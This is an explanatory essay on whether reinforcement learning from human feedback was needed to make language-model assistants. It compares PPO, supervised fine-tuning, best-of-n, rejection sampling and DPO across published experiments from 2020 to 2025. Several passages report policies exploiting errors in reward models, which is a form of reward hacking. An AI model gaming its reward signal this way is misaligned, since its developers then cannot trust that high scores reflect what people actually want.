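# Was reinforcement learning necessary to turn language models into aligned assistants?

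## How assistants were trained in 2022, and three meanings of "necessary"

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that answers questions and carries out written instructions. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, most of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which developers then train to respond to users in a stage called post-training. In 2022 two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, published post-training methods that relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. In RLHF, people compared the model's answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. RLHF became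 standard across the industry, but that doesn't settle whether assistants needed it, because researchers have since built capable ones without parts of the 2022 methods.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A user who asks GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might instead get the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because GPT-3 produces whatever would plausibly follow the request on a random web page.

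*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives some starker examples. Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. It responded to a question about the purpose of a list in a piece of code with four multiple-choice options and no answer. Both are sensible continuations, since writing exercises and exam questions do come in lists. However, Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate this behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time.

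So GPT-3 often had the ability to do a task, but users could not count on it to do so. A carefully chosen prefix of worked examples brought out some of this ability, and two OpenAI researchers held a contest, spending an hour each, to find the best prefix. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says its training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If that is right, a simpler procedure might have unlocked them too.

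### The recipe in three steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into the company's web interface.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations, answers that labelers had written by hand for about 13,000 prompts. For the earliest models, the labelers also had to invent the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to a base model. SFT works like pretraining, raising the probability of each next token in the demonstration. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF and post-training, Nathan Lambert explains that developers usually train the model to predict only the response, not the user's words, so it learns how to respond rather than how to ask. A demonstration gives the model one good answer but doesn't show how much worse other answers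 would be.

The second step supplied that information by having labelers rank four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs of answers, which OpenAI used to train a reward model. This was a language model with 6 billion parameters whose last layer outputs a single score instead of next-token probabilities.

To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

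P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). That loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

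Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's counterpart to the InstructGPT paper, by comparing predicted with actual choices. Reward models that had seen only helpfulness comparisons matched the formula very closely, while those that had also seen comparisons about harm were slightly underconfident. The scores became less reliable towards the top of the range, which matters because the last step trains the model towards high scores.

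The third step was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model being trained, now called the policy, receives a prompt from a pool of about 31,000 and writes an answer, which the reward model scores in place of a human labeler. A second network, the value function, predicts that score. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable if it scores above the prediction and less probable if it scores below. PPO also limits how much the policy gains from changing a lot on any one batch. The cycle repeats with new answers, for 256,000 in all.

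The quantity that this step maximizes is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy π, and π_ref a reference model, normally the one from the SFT step. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from the reference model's, and β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into strange text that the reward model, trained only on ordinary answers, mistakenly scores highly.

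Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. At that setting, the penalty is only about 0.09 points of reward for an answer that the policy makes 100 times as likely as the reference model does. For a 200-token answer in which every token has become one and a half times as likely, the penalty is about 1.6 points. Their main variant also added a third term, ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, because PPO alone had made the models worse at some academic tasks.

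Anthropic's recipe differed in ways that bear on which steps were necessary. Bai and colleagues did not train on human-written demonstrations. They started from a model that behaved roughly as if it had been prompted with exemplary dialogues. Their KL coefficient was 0.001, and they wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". They also collected new comparisons on their latest policies and retrained about once a week. They considered only human feedback, a reward model and RLHF training essential. OpenAI's product also departed slightly from its published recipe. According to an OpenAI footnote, the InstructGPT models that customers used came from "a similar but slightly different training method".

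### Four parts under one name

The name RLHF covers at least four things that a developer can keep or drop separately: preference data, a reward model, fresh samples from the current policy, and a reinforcement learning optimizer such as PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) remarks that methods called RLHF always learn from preferences but don't always involve humans or reinforcement learning.

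Four alternatives recur in the later literature. In rejection sampling, the developer samples many answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more, in Lambert's guidance), keeps those that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes on them with the SFT loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the objective above so that the policy can be trained directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. Curated SFT fine-tunes on a small set of carefully chosen demonstrations, with no further training. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher that is already an assistant.

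| Method | Preference data | Reward model | Fresh samples from the current policy | RL optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 recipe with PPO | yes | yes | yes, throughout | yes |
| Rejection sampling | yes | yes | once per round | no |
| DPO | yes | no | no | no |
| Curated SFT | no | no | no | no |
| Distillation | not for the student | not for the student | no, in its basic form | not for the student |

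Ivison and colleagues use the term "offline RL" broadly enough to include DPO, which in its standard form fits a classification loss to a fixed dataset and never samples from the policy.

Replacing PPO with DPO removes three of the parts in the table at once, so if the two models perform differently, even with the same base model and preference data, we can't tell which part was responsible. Rejection sampling is closer to PPO, because it keeps the preference data and the reward model and differs only in the optimizer and in how often the samples are renewed. Ivison and colleagues divide the subject differently, into preference data, learning algorithm, reward model and the prompts for policy training, which puts both fresh samples and the optimizer under "learning algorithm".

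### Three meanings of "necessary"

The strictest claim is that RLHF was necessary in principle, meaning that no other method can reach the same quality. A single assistant made without reinforcement learning at any stage would refute this if it matched an RLHF model built from the same base model and rated by the same judges. Failures of the alternatives support the claim only weakly, since someone may yet find a better alternative. "The same quality" also depends on what one measures, because two models can tie on short chat prompts and differ on mathematics, refusals or long conversations.

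A more modest claim is that RLHF was necessary in 2022, meaning that nothing else would have worked with the base models, data and money of the time. The best evidence comes from experiments of the period, or later ones restricted to what was then available. LIMA, a 2023 experiment with a small curated dataset, is weaker evidence on this claim than on the first because it used a newer base model. DPO needs only preference pairs and a reference model, which both companies had in 2022, but nobody published the method until 2023. Whether it counts as an alternative depends on whether we include ideas that no one had yet had. Google's dialogue model LaMDA, from the same period, did not use reinforcement learning. According to Bai and colleagues, it learned from human data through a mix of supervised techniques, with absolute ratings instead of comparisons.

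Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning with PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Reinforcement learning therefore used about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning but less than 2% as much as pretraining, so compute was not the deciding factor. Labelers' time and engineering effort are harder to measure, but a fair account would have to include them.

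Reinforcement learning may also be necessary upstream, if an assistant can do without it only because it learned from another model that was trained with it. Assessing this requires knowing who or what wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers. Theוquestion matters for recent work. Lambert describes synthetic data as the dominant way to build SFT datasets, with strong existing models writing the answers. Preference data can also come from models. In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, the best-performing preference dataset was synthetic, with language models producing both the answers and the ratings. Refuting the upstream claim would require an assistant whose demonstrations and judgements came from people, or from models with no reinforcement learning in their own history. Strictly, its base model should also predate the spread of chatbot text on the web, since pretraining on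 such text is a weak form of copying.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a different case

Since 2024 developers have also used reinforcement learning heavily and successfully for another purpose, but that success does not necessarily vindicate the whole 2022 recipe, because the newer method uses only part of it. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published post-training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the RLHF objective and PPO but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. A verifiably correct answer earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns zero. Of the recipe's four parts, this keeps the fresh samples and the optimizer and drops the preference data and the reward model.

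Such a check exists for a sum or a piece of code. But *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists creative writing and nuanced, open-ended dialogue as open challenges for the method, and these are among an assistant's main tasks. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorized.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran something close to a natural experiment when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model without SFT, using rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format. The model reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its output was hard to read and mixed languages. To make the finished model, R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, a round of rejection sampling and SFT, and a second stage of reinforcement learning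 for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in that last stage. It had avoided neural reward models in the large-scale reasoning runs because a policy can learn to exploit their errors.

R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning when a program can check the answer, but it is not evidence that preference-based reinforcement learning was needed to make an assistant. If anything, it shows that a model can reason well and still be a poor assistant. DeepSeek's decision to add a preference stage suggests that its researchers found one useful. But they also added demonstrations and rejection sampling, so we could only measure how much the preference stage contributed by running an experiment that omits it or replaces it with DPO.

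## What the experiments of 2020 to 2022 showed about reinforcement learning

To measure what reinforcement learning contributed, an experiment has to compare it with supervised training that uses the same base model and the same human data. OpenAI and Anthropic compared their RLHF models with supervised ones before 2023, but the supervised models usually used much less human data. The comparisons therefore show the value of the extra data and reinforcement learning together better than they show the value of reinforcement learning alone.

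### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI first tried the recipe on a narrower task, summarizing Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues. The supervised models learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The RLHF models started as supervised models of this kind and then learned from paid labelers' comparisons of summaries, about 64,000 in all. Labelers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

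A model that imitated the Reddit users perfectly would score 50%, so the supervised arm was already close to the best score its data allowed. The RLHF arm could exceed 50% because its labelers judged the quality of summaries, and nobody had paid them to write better ones for the supervised arm to copy. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of their data kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations.

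### InstructGPT and its opponents

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to open-ended instructions. On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). The figure fell to 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prefix of examples. In the best-known result, labelers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. All of these comparisons are against a base model with no fine-tuning, so they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the demonstrations.

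The figure that comes closest to doing so is a win rate of 73.4%, plus or minus 2 points, against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The methods section identifies that model as the baseline and explains that the researchers chose it because its performance was near the middle of the models they compared. The introduction says only "our baseline", which a reader could take to mean GPT-3, but the main results chart in the conference version by Ouyang and colleagues also measures every model against the SFT model. So labelers preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the one trained on demonstrations alone by nearly three to one.

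That is a large gain, but it is surprising next to the 71% win rate against GPT-3 with a prefix. Together, the two figures suggest that 13,000 demonstrations improved GPT-3 no more than a good prefix did, yet Ouyang and colleagues rank the SFT model above the prompted one. The margins of error overlap, and win rates against different opponents don't have to fit on a single scale. The figures are therefore a reason to look at how the team built the supervised model, though they don't prove it was weak.

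In the same experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tested two other supervised models, which they made by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from either FLAN or T0. These datasets are collections of academic language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. Against the SFT baseline, the T0 model won 26.8% of the time and the FLAN model 29.8%. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the T0 model 79% of the time and to the FLAN model 78%.

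Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. Academic datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these two made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. The datasets also lack the variety of real requests. More training on the same data would probably not have helped, since the reward model's scores for the FLAN model stopped rising after 400,000 examples.

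The comparison with FLAN and T0 also shows how much the data mattered. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time, so replacing a million academic examples with 13,000 demonstrations, while keeping the supervised method, raised the win rate by 20 to 23 points. Adding the rankings and PPO raised it by another 23. Choosing better examples to imitate therefore helped about as much as the rankings and PPO combined, and we don't know how much more an even better set of demonstrations would have helped.

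OpenAI also checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of the 40 people who trained it. It hired a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data, and their preferences were much the same. It also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the original labelers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers whose data they were trained on.

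### What else differed between the two arms

The largest difference is the human data, because the SFT model never learned from the rankings. Labelers judged more than 130,000 answers to produce them, in addition to writing the demonstrations that both arms shared. The experiment did not test spending that labour on more demonstrations, or using the rankings without reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues list the second idea among their open questions, suggesting "simpler behavior cloning methods that use a subset of the comparison data". Behaviour cloning is another term for supervised imitation, which in practice would mean fine-tuning on the answers that labelers had ranked highest, and OpenAI already had everything it needed to try this.

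The prompts used for reinforcement learning also resembled those in the final test, while most of those used for supervised training did not. Customers had sent only 11% of the training prompts in the SFT dataset, and labelers had written the rest. Many of the labelers' prompts were very similar to each other, because OpenAI built several training examples from a single instruction by swapping the sample questions and answers in it. All the PPO and test prompts came from customers. SFT prompts averaged 408 tokens, compared with 166 for PPO prompts and 115 for test prompts.

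Its demonstrations were also short. Labelers' answers to their own prompts had a median length of 18 tokens, perhaps a dozen words, and their answers to customers' prompts had a median of 39 tokens. A model that imitates such answers will tend to be terse, and it may have lost votes for this when customers had asked for a story or an essay.

Two smaller details also complicate the comparison between SFT and PPO. PPO started from a different model than the SFT baseline. OpenAI trained the baseline for 16 passes over the demonstrations, and trained PPO's starting model for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. OpenAI also chose the final SFT model by its score from the reward model, because it had found that this score predicted human ratings better than the usual measure of fit. The baseline therefore benefited slightly from the preference data, though far less than if it had been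 trained on that data.

Apart from that last detail, the known differences favour reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that demonstrations, rankings and PPO together beat demonstrations alone by a wide margin. It doesn't show how much of that margin came from PPO, because a supervised model given the same rankings and prompts might have closed part of it.

### Where the supervised model did better

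Overall preference also does not show how the models differ on particular qualities. Two measures in the table come from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT and are averages over all model sizes. The others are automatic test results that Ouyang and colleagues report for the largest models. The InstructGPT column refers to the main variant, for which OpenAI mixed pretraining text into PPO.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
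|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | not given | 90.2% |
| Answers with invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | not given | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| DROP, reading comprehension with worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension with worked examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
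| French to English translation with worked examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

About three quarters of the improvement in suitability for a customer assistant was already there after SFT. For a company deciding whether it could put a model in front of customers, suitability is arguably a more relevant measure than which of two answers a labeler prefers.

InstructGPT invented facts more than twice as often as the SFT model. Labelers counted these on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the text supplied. The body of the paper gives InstructGPT's rate as 21% instead of 17.2%. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, but the SFT model's rate is lower than either figure. The model trained with reinforcement learning, InstructGPT, therefore hallucinated less than GPT-3 but more than the SFT model.

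Ouyang and colleagues did not test why. One likely reason is that a model trained on answers of 18 tokens has little room to make things up. Another is that OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on the earlier judgements could well score a full answer with a small invention above a bare answer with none.

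By contrast, results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, favored PPO over SFT. The SFT model gave true answers about half the time, but only about half of those were informative. PPO produced answers that were both true and informative far more often. An automatic judge produced these figures, though, and according to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains. Human raters found smaller improvements, with InstructGPT about twice as likely as GPT-3 to give a true and informative answer.

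The academic tests in the last three rows show a drop in performance, mainly from PPO, that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". The SFT model matched GPT-3 on DROP and scored about four points lower on SQuAD, while PPO alone scored nearly eight points lower on DROP and 18 lower on SQuAD. Mixing pretraining text into PPO training recovered most of these losses but doubled the training time.

PPO was also harder to tune. In the smaller models, every run of plain PPO above a certain learning rate diverged, meaning training broke down. Human ratings were best with a KL penalty coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with no penalty or a very strong one. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

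### Anthropic's prompts, preferences and policies

Anthropic's researchers began by asking how far they could get without reinforcement learning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and placed them before each user's request. This alone made large base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, behave much more like assistants.

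A long prefix takes up space in the limited stretch of text that a model can process. So they also trained the model to act without the prefix as it had acted with it, a method they named context distillation. If C is the prefix, p₀ the original model and p the model in training, the method minimizes

KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

averaged over texts X. The loss is zero when the new model, seeing no prefix, gives every continuation the probability that the old one gave it after reading the 14 conversations. The procedure needs no labelers and no reward.

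Askell and colleagues then compared three ways of training a model to recognize good answers: imitating good examples, sorting answers into good and bad, and learning from rankings. Learning from rankings worked much better than imitation and often improved faster as models grew, while sorting did about as well as imitation. This supports the idea that rankings contain information that demonstrations lack. But the experiment tested how well models could tell better answers from worse ones, and none of the three methods used reinforcement learning to train a model to write answers. The result is a good argument for collecting preference data, but it doesn't show how that data should be used.

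In 2022, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The first dataset contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, the latter from conversations in which workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. Later rounds added more than 70,000 comparisons, nearly all about helpfulness, using answers from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained on this data with RLHF to the context-distilled model. The alignment tax depended on model size. Small models got worse at academic tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters generally held steady or improved.

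The supervised model in this experiment was weaker than OpenAI's. The context-distilled model learned its manner from 14 conversations, while the RLHF models' training also drew on about 160,000 human judgements, so it is unsurprising that they won. The experiment does show that a developer with plenty of preference data could get a good assistant with almost no human-written demonstrations.

### The models that customers used

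OpenAI's products offer another comparison, though not a planned experiment. In early 2021, the company deployed its first InstructGPT model, which it had trained only on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their later prompts from what customers typed into that model. It was evidently useful enough for people to use it for real tasks a year before the paper on RLHF appeared.

Its better-known successors were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This is close to rejection sampling, except that people rather than a reward model select the answers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, with PPO and a reward model.

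Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports a few days' worth of simple tests comparing text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO, to text-davinci-002. Scale had an interest in the outcome because it supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for text-davinci-003, but its results were mixed. Both models classified 250 restaurant and business reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a gap of 11 reviews that could easily be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's, and about the same as text-davinci-002's with examples.

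PPO's advantage here was that the new model could follow an instruction without being shown how, while the older model did the task just as well once it had been shown. That fits OpenAI's view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to access. In a sample of 100, human judges also preferred the new model's explanations of its classifications about 75% of the time, even though only the older model had an example to follow. The new model was also better at rhyme and metre.

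Scale also found it wordier. Its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65% longer than the older model's, and when asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words to the older model's 23. Scale judged the extra material usually beneficial, but advised customers who valued brevity to stay with text-davinci-002.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of using PPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI warned that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so the later model may have had better data as well as a different algorithm. It did not publish the datasets or fully describe text-davinci-003's training before PPO, which may have included FeedME. The tests were also small. Still, they show that in 2022 a model whose last training stage was supervised could compete with its PPO successor on at least some tasks.

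### A mistaken belief about text-davinci-002

For most of 2022, many researchers reasonably thought that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. In January, OpenAI had announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its commercial service and described RLHF as the "core technique" for training them. It mentioned only in a footnote that the deployed versions were trained with a different method, which it promised to describe in a later publication. It did so that autumn in an index of models for researchers, which listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under FeedME.

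The mistake affected research. One researcher wrote a long essay about how text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same answer, and attributed this to RLHF. The researcher discussed it with dozens of people over months, and none of them corrected the premise. After learning that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF, the researcher retitled the essay. The observations were still valid, but they now suggested that supervised fine-tuning could also make a model's answers less varied.

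The matter came up again in 2025, when a commenter on an online forum accused OpenAI of lying about its research. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, although readers could easily believe it was. This commenter added that the company had done little to correct that belief, while individual employees had. The first commenter answered that practically everyone had misread the documents in the same way, and maintained that OpenAI had been at least extremely misleading for ten months.

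OpenAI disclosed the difference in a footnote on the day of the announcement, so it is hard to argue that the company lied. The case that it misled readers is stronger, because in the main text it gave the same name to models made by two methods and credited the method it had not used for the product.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as reinforcement learning. Some researchers include repeated fine-tuning on a model's own highly rated answers, because it also steers the model towards whatever earns a high rating. Others reserve the term for methods that assign credit to individual steps in an answer. By the narrower definition, the default models on OpenAI's service for most of 2022 were trained without reinforcement learning.

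These models may still have depended on reinforcement learning indirectly. According to Jan Leike, the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. OpenAI has not said whether it trained any of those earlier models with PPO. If it did, text-davinci-002 learned partly by imitating the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning.

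## Learning from preferences without reinforcement learning

OpenAI's FeedME, the method behind text-davinci-002, used human ratings only to choose which answers the model would imitate. Developers can make fuller use of preference data without PPO. They can train a reward model and use it to select the best of several sampled answers, or they can use DPO to train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

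### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n requires no further training of the policy. For each prompt, the system samples n answers, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The returned answers score higher, on average, than single samples from the policy, so the user is in effect talking to a different policy.

The KL divergence that the 2022 recipe penalizes also measures how far this new policy has moved from the original. Researchers commonly used the formula

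KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). A typical best-of-16 answer is then about six times as probable under the new policy as under the original.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound, not the exact value as many papers had claimed. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a reward that favours 1. As n grows, best-of-n sampling returns 1 almost every time, but its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each possible answer is so unlikely that the n samples hardly ever repeat, as one would expect with paragraphs of text.

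The bound grows with the logarithm of n, so large moves require a very large number of samples. Best-of-64 can move the policy at most 3.17 nats, and moving it 10 nats would take at least 60,000 samples for every prompt. PPO has no such limit. For small moves, however, few methods do better than best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which it achieved a higher win rate than KL-penalized reinforcement learning at the same distance from the original model.

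They also prove that best-of-n can win against the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. If the original policy generates one more answer to compete with the best of the first n, and no two answers tie, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, so the extra one wins with probability 1/(n + 1). For n = 16 the limit is 94%, and for n = 64 it is over 98%. But these are win rates according to the reward model, which predicts people's preferences imperfectly.

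### Best-of-n against PPO in WebGPT

In December 2021, a month before it announced InstructGPT, OpenAI published a direct comparison of best-of-n and PPO. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web through a text-only browser and quoting its sources. They first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it both to pick the best of n answers and to train a policy with PPO.

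Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time, compared with only 58% for the PPO model's answers. Best-of-64 worked hardly better with the PPO model than with the imitation model, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of the models in their main tests. Answers from the largest of these models beat the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

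Best-of-64 had an advantage over PPO because it had 64 attempts at each question instead of one. Nakano and colleagues note that extra attempts are especially useful on the web, where the model can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which ones helped. They also suggest that PPO may have exploited more errors in the reward model, because most of the comparisons it was trained on came from imitation and best-of-n models. PPO also needs tuning, unlike best-of-n.

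They warn that choosing the number of training passes and the sampling temperature (which sets how random the model's choices are) more carefully for the imitation model "closed much of the gap" they had first seen between it and PPO. This warning applies to any comparison with a supervised model.

WebGPT therefore counts against the claim that reinforcement learning was necessary in 2022, at least for answering questions with references. OpenAI already had a method that used the same reward model and gave better answers than reinforcement learning did. Its drawback was that it had to generate 64 answers to every message for as long as the product was in service, whereas PPO does most of its computation during training.

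### Rejection sampling and Llama 2

Rejection sampling also moves the extra computation into training, so the finished model needs only one attempt per message. WebGPT's developers used "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n itself, but here the term includes the fine-tuning that follows. The developer trains the policy to imitate its own best-scored answers, and can then repeat the process with the improved policy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives RAFT as another name for the same algorithm.

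Meta used rejection sampling for most of the development of its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected 27,540 demonstrations and then more than 1.4 million human comparisons. It trained two reward models on the comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It then produced five successive versions with RLHF, using only rejection sampling up to the fourth. After that, it applied rejection sampling and then ran PPO on the resulting model.

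*Llama 2* describes rejection sampling and PPO as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling generates many answers to each prompt, while PPO generates one. But PPO updates the policy after each small batch and uses the updated policy to generate the next answers, whereas rejection sampling generates a whole dataset using the policy from the start of the round. Repeating the rounds, as Meta did, makes the two methods more alike. *Llama 2* classes both as reinforcement learning, using the broader definition of the term.

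According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third version, before Meta introduced PPO. Those reward models may well favour Llama 2, since it was trained to score highly on them. When GPT-4 was the judge, the lead was smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters put the finished 70-billion-parameter model about level with ChatGPT; it won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. Rejection sampling evidently improved the model a great deal, but because the finished model had also been trained with PPO, the human ratings don't show whether rejection sampling alone could have produced one as good.

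Meta noticed only by reading the output that the third version, trained solely on the second version's samples, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. It fixed this by training on the best samples from all earlier versions. Only the largest model generated samples, and the others learned to imitate them, so for the smaller models this stage was distillation.

### Deriving DPO

Best-of-n and rejection sampling both need a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a model without one. The paper started from the objective that PPO maximizes in the 2022 recipe, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, and rearranged it in four steps.

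**The best possible policy.** For any given reward function r, the policy that maximizes the objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

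To check that π* is optimal, one can rewrite the objective for a prompt x as

β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*. So the problem has an exact solution, π*, but a developer can't use it directly because computing Z(x) would mean scoring every possible text.

**The reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

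r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

On this reading, a policy implies a reward function, which gives a high reward to the answers that the policy makes more probable than the reference model does. This is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

**Substitution into the Bradley-Terry formula.** The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels:

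P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln[π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β ln[π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

The quantity that nobody could compute is gone.

**The loss.** It remains to replace π* with the policy in training, π, and to adjust π until the formula predicts the choices that people actually made. If y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

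This is the loss that OpenAI used to train its reward model, with β times a log-ratio replacing each score. Computing it requires only the probabilities that two models assign to two existing texts.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, compared with the reference model, the policy's log-probability is 2 higher for the chosen answer and 3 lower for the rejected one. This makes the chosen answer 7.4 times as probable and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the implied probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer is σ(0.5) = 62%, and the loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.47. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, this probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

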